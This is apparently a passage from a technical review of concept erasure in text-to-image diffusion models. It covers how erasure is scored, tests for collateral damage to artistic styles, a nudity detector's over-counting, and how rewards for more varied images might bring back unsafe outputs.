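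Evidence about artistic styles is harder to interpret because erasure papers use familiar scores for a different purpose. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses LPIPS to measure how far an erased style has moved from the original, not how much the pictures for one prompt vary, so a high value for that style means the erasure worked. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) also describes LPIPS as a distance from the original model, and argues that a fair comparison would need a model retrained without the concept. These scores don't show whether a style has become less varied.

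To measure damage to other styles, a tester could erase one painter's style from a model, then ask the original and edited versions for pictures in the manner of ten other painters, some closely related to the first and some not. Art historians who don't know which version made each picture could judge whether the styles are still recognisable. If only the most closely related styles have become harder to recognise, the developer can warn users about them, but if all ten have, the method has damaged the model's ability to paint.

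Safety scores can hide artistic losses. Yousaf and colleagues illustrate unsafe prompts that include requests for a painting of Venus and for a scene, in the style of the 19th-century painter Bouguereau, of an assassin striking a victim. A method scores better if it prevents such pictures, whether or not the developer's policy would allow them in a gallery.

The nudity detector adds to the problem because it counts bellies and armpits. On one set of prompts, these made up 279 of its 613 detections in the original model's images. SAGE reduced the total to 15. A model could do well on this count by covering up every swimmer and dancer, so testers should also request harmless pictures with bare skin and check what the figures are wearing.

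### When more variety weakens the safeguards

Restoring variety could also bring back what the safety method removed. Suppose a model draws ten pictures for "people at the beach", nine with swimwear and one nude. A reward for variety favours the nude because it is the most unusual. Tan and colleagues trained FLUX with such a reward. In a small blind study, people found its pictures more varied than those from ordinary preference tuning in 82% of comparisons. The tests covered quality and diversity, so they can't show whether unsafe pictures also became more common.

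The nearest evidence comes from an earlier form of SAGE's neighbour penalty. Preserving the original relations among harmless prompts can also preserve their links to nudity, so Yousaf and colleagues designed the penalty to hold even when they push the embeddings towards nudity. Without that precaution, the average success rate of attacks rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and from 2.8% to 14.0% on one set of 107 attacks. CLIPScore improved only from 26.4 to 26.5.

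This result is more a warning than a measurement of the risk. The penalty preserves differences between prompts rather than variety among pictures. The result may also be partly noise, because changing the number of neighbours from 15 to other values between 5 and 100 gave success rates from 1.4% to 4.1%, with no clear trend. The spread penalty, which also restores something of the original model, left protection almost unchanged.

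A more varied model can show an unsafe image to more users without producing more unsafe images overall. On Xue and colleagues' unsafe prompts, 24.7% of the unsteered FLUX.1 Dev images were unsafe, but 54.0% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten tries. If the ten images for each prompt had been identical, the two figures would have been equal. If each image had independently had a 24.7% chance of being unsafe, about 94% of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image. Tests of methods that increase variety should therefore report both rates.

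An output filter can reduce this risk, but one trained mainly on ordinary pictures may make more mistakes on unusual ones. After the model's pictures become more varied, the tester should measure again how many harmless pictures the filter blocks and how many unsafe ones it misses.
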